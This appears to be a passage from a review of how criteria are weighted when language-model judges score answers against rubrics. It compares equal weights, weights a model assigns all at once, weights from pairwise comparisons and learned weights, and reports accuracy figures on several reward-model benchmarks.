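Each v is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and the weights, w, add up to 1. The formula applies the weights, so the weighting doesn't depend on the model following them. Formulas predict job performance better than experts do, and in the RLIE experiments formulas were usually more accurate than models.

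Many systems give every criterion the same weight. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses two answers about the capital of France to show why this is a problem. The wrong answer wins because it has a heading and a friendly closing, which together count for more than being correct.

In Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting, a model compares every pair of criteria and judges which one matters more for the request. It sees each pair in both orders, and a preference counts only if it is the same both times. The method treats the preferred criterion as a fixed number of times as important as the other. The principal eigenvector of the table of these ratios then gives weights whose ratios fit the comparisons as a whole. If the comparisons contradict one another too much, the model reconsiders them.

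For example, suppose a model ranks skills above experience and experience above school prestige, and the fixed ratio is 2. The table of ratios is then

| | Skills | Experience | Prestige |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Experience | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Prestige | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

and the weights come out at 49, 31 and 20 percent. These weights reflect only the order of the criteria, so a model that thinks skills matter six times as much as prestige has no way to express it.

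Yang and colleagues compared this method with equal weights and with weights that a model assigned to all the criteria at once. All three methods used the same criteria and the same judgements of whether each answer met them, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the weights.

| | Equal weights (%) | Weights assigned at once (%) | Weights from comparisons (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1 | 77.8 | 79.5 |
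| ResearchQA | 58.3 | 58.9 | 61.2 |
| JudgeBench | 76.2 | 77.0 | 78.3 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0 | 73.1 | 76.9 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.5 | 80.2 | 81.8 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0 | 72.3 | 76.2 |

The weights from comparisons were 1.3 to 4.2 points more accurate than equal weights. The researchers chose the fixed ratio and the limit on contradictions separately for each benchmark, which may have helped. However, they report that any ratio of 2 or more worked about equally well.

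Weights assigned all at once are the closest to what a judge produces when it writes a weighted rubric. They changed accuracy by between −0.9 and +0.8 points compared with no weights. Even a judge that followed such weights perfectly would gain little accuracy, partly because different positive weights tend to produce similar totals, as John and Edwards showed for people.

In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) also changed the formula while keeping the criteria and judgements fixed. Compared with using weights that a model had assigned on a scale from 1 to 5, three alternative formulas changed accuracy by between −1.7 and +0.3 points. The two studies are compatible because Qian and colleagues did not test equal weights or weights from comparisons.

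Weights made a much larger difference in *Support Vector Rubrics*. Its method learns roughly a thousand criteria, and a weight for each, from pairs of answers that people have already compared. For each new request, it selects six criteria and combines the judgements by formula. GPT-OSS-120B reached 82.8% with this method, close to its 83.1% with human rubrics. Giving the six selected criteria equal weights reduced its score to 64.3%.

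The top criterion alone achieved 81.5%, so equal weights probably hurt performance so much because they let five less relevant criteria outweigh the best one. People's preferences had also shaped the method's weights, whereas the other two studies relied on a model's opinion of what mattered. Some of the method's success may be specific to RubricBench, since the training pairs came from one of its source datasets, although the researchers removed overlapping text.

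A formula can also put some criteria strictly before others. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) ranks answers by how well they satisfy hard rules, and uses the average score on softer principles only to break ties. That would keep good style from making up for a broken requirement. The hard rules produced ties in 41% to 42% of pairs, and the principles favoured the preferred answer in only 58% to 59% of those ties.

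Fixed formulas do not always beat a model's own verdict. With human rubrics, the formulas in Yang and colleagues' study reached 77% to 80% on RubricBench, while most judges that read the same rubrics and reached their own verdicts scored 82% to 85%. The studies used different models, so the formulas may not explain the gap. But a formula that receives only passes and failures treats barely meeting a criterion the same as meeting it well, while a judge comparing two answers can consider the difference. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, accuracy fell from 82.8% to 79.7% when the judge scored each answer separately instead of comparing the two on each criterion.

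Which model checks the criteria can matter more than how the criteria are weighted. On the chat questions from RM-Bench, Yang and colleagues found that accuracy with equal weights ranged from 66.8% to 74.0%, depending on which of five models did the checking. Replacing equal weights with weights from comparisons added 0.3 to 2.9 percentage points.
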